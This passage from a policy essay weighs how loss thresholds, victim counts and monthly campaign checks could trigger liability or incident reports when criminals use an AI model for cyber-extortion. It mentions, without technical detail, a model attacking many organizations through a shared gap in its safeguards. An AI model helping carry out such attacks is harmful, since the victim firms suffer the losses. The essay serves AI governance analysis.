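A law could also answer the objection about popular products by counting only losses that would not have happened without the model. If the 400 groups would each have taken $2.2 million with their old methods, the model added $800,000 per group, or $320 million in total. If the extortion group had no earlier history, the whole $1.2 billion is added loss. A popular model that criminals used only in place of older tools would add very little.

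A test of added loss is closer to what people usually mean when they call a model dangerous, but it would need a threshold much higher than $1 billion to pick out exceptional models. Given Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of worldwide cybercrime, almost any model that made criminals slightly more efficient could add $1 billion in losses.

A developer can forecast how losses would differ with and without its model, but it could not work out within 15 days of an attack how much a gang would have stolen by other means. The measure therefore suits the assessment before release much better than the duty to report.

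### Lower thresholds for reports than for liability

Most arguments against aggregation concern rules with heavy consequences. A mistaken report takes some of a developer's staff time, while a mistaken finding of strict liability could cost it billions. This is a good reason to set a much lower loss threshold for reporting than for liability.

The EU already asks for reports at a much lower level of harm. Its code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign approaches. The NIS2 threshold of €500,000 is less than a thousandth of California's, though it applies to a company's own losses.

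In the extortion case, linked losses would pass a $50 million reporting threshold after about ten days, when the group had robbed 167 firms. The other 3,833 might then benefit from a warning. But the developer would rarely know when losses had reached that total.

A count of victims would be easier to apply. It could be modeled on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's alternative test of ten damaged computers. For example, a developer would report when it had good reason to believe that its model had attacked ten or more organizations in one campaign. The extortion group reaches ten victims on its first day. The 400 groups each robbed one firm, so counting victims by attacker would not trigger the rule, but a count based on a shared gap in the safeguards would include them.

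The obvious drawback is more reports, many of them about minor events. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists about one case every two days for 2026, and developers presumably know of many more that nobody has published. A state office could probably read several reports a day, and if it received too many, it could raise the minimum number of victims that triggers a report.

Developers would still have an incentive not to link attacks, but a monthly check like DORA's would partly address this. If a developer had to search its records each month for accounts that appeared to be part of the same campaign, failing to search would be a violation. In the extortion case, the first check could reveal about 500 victims while the remaining 3,500 still had time to protect themselves.
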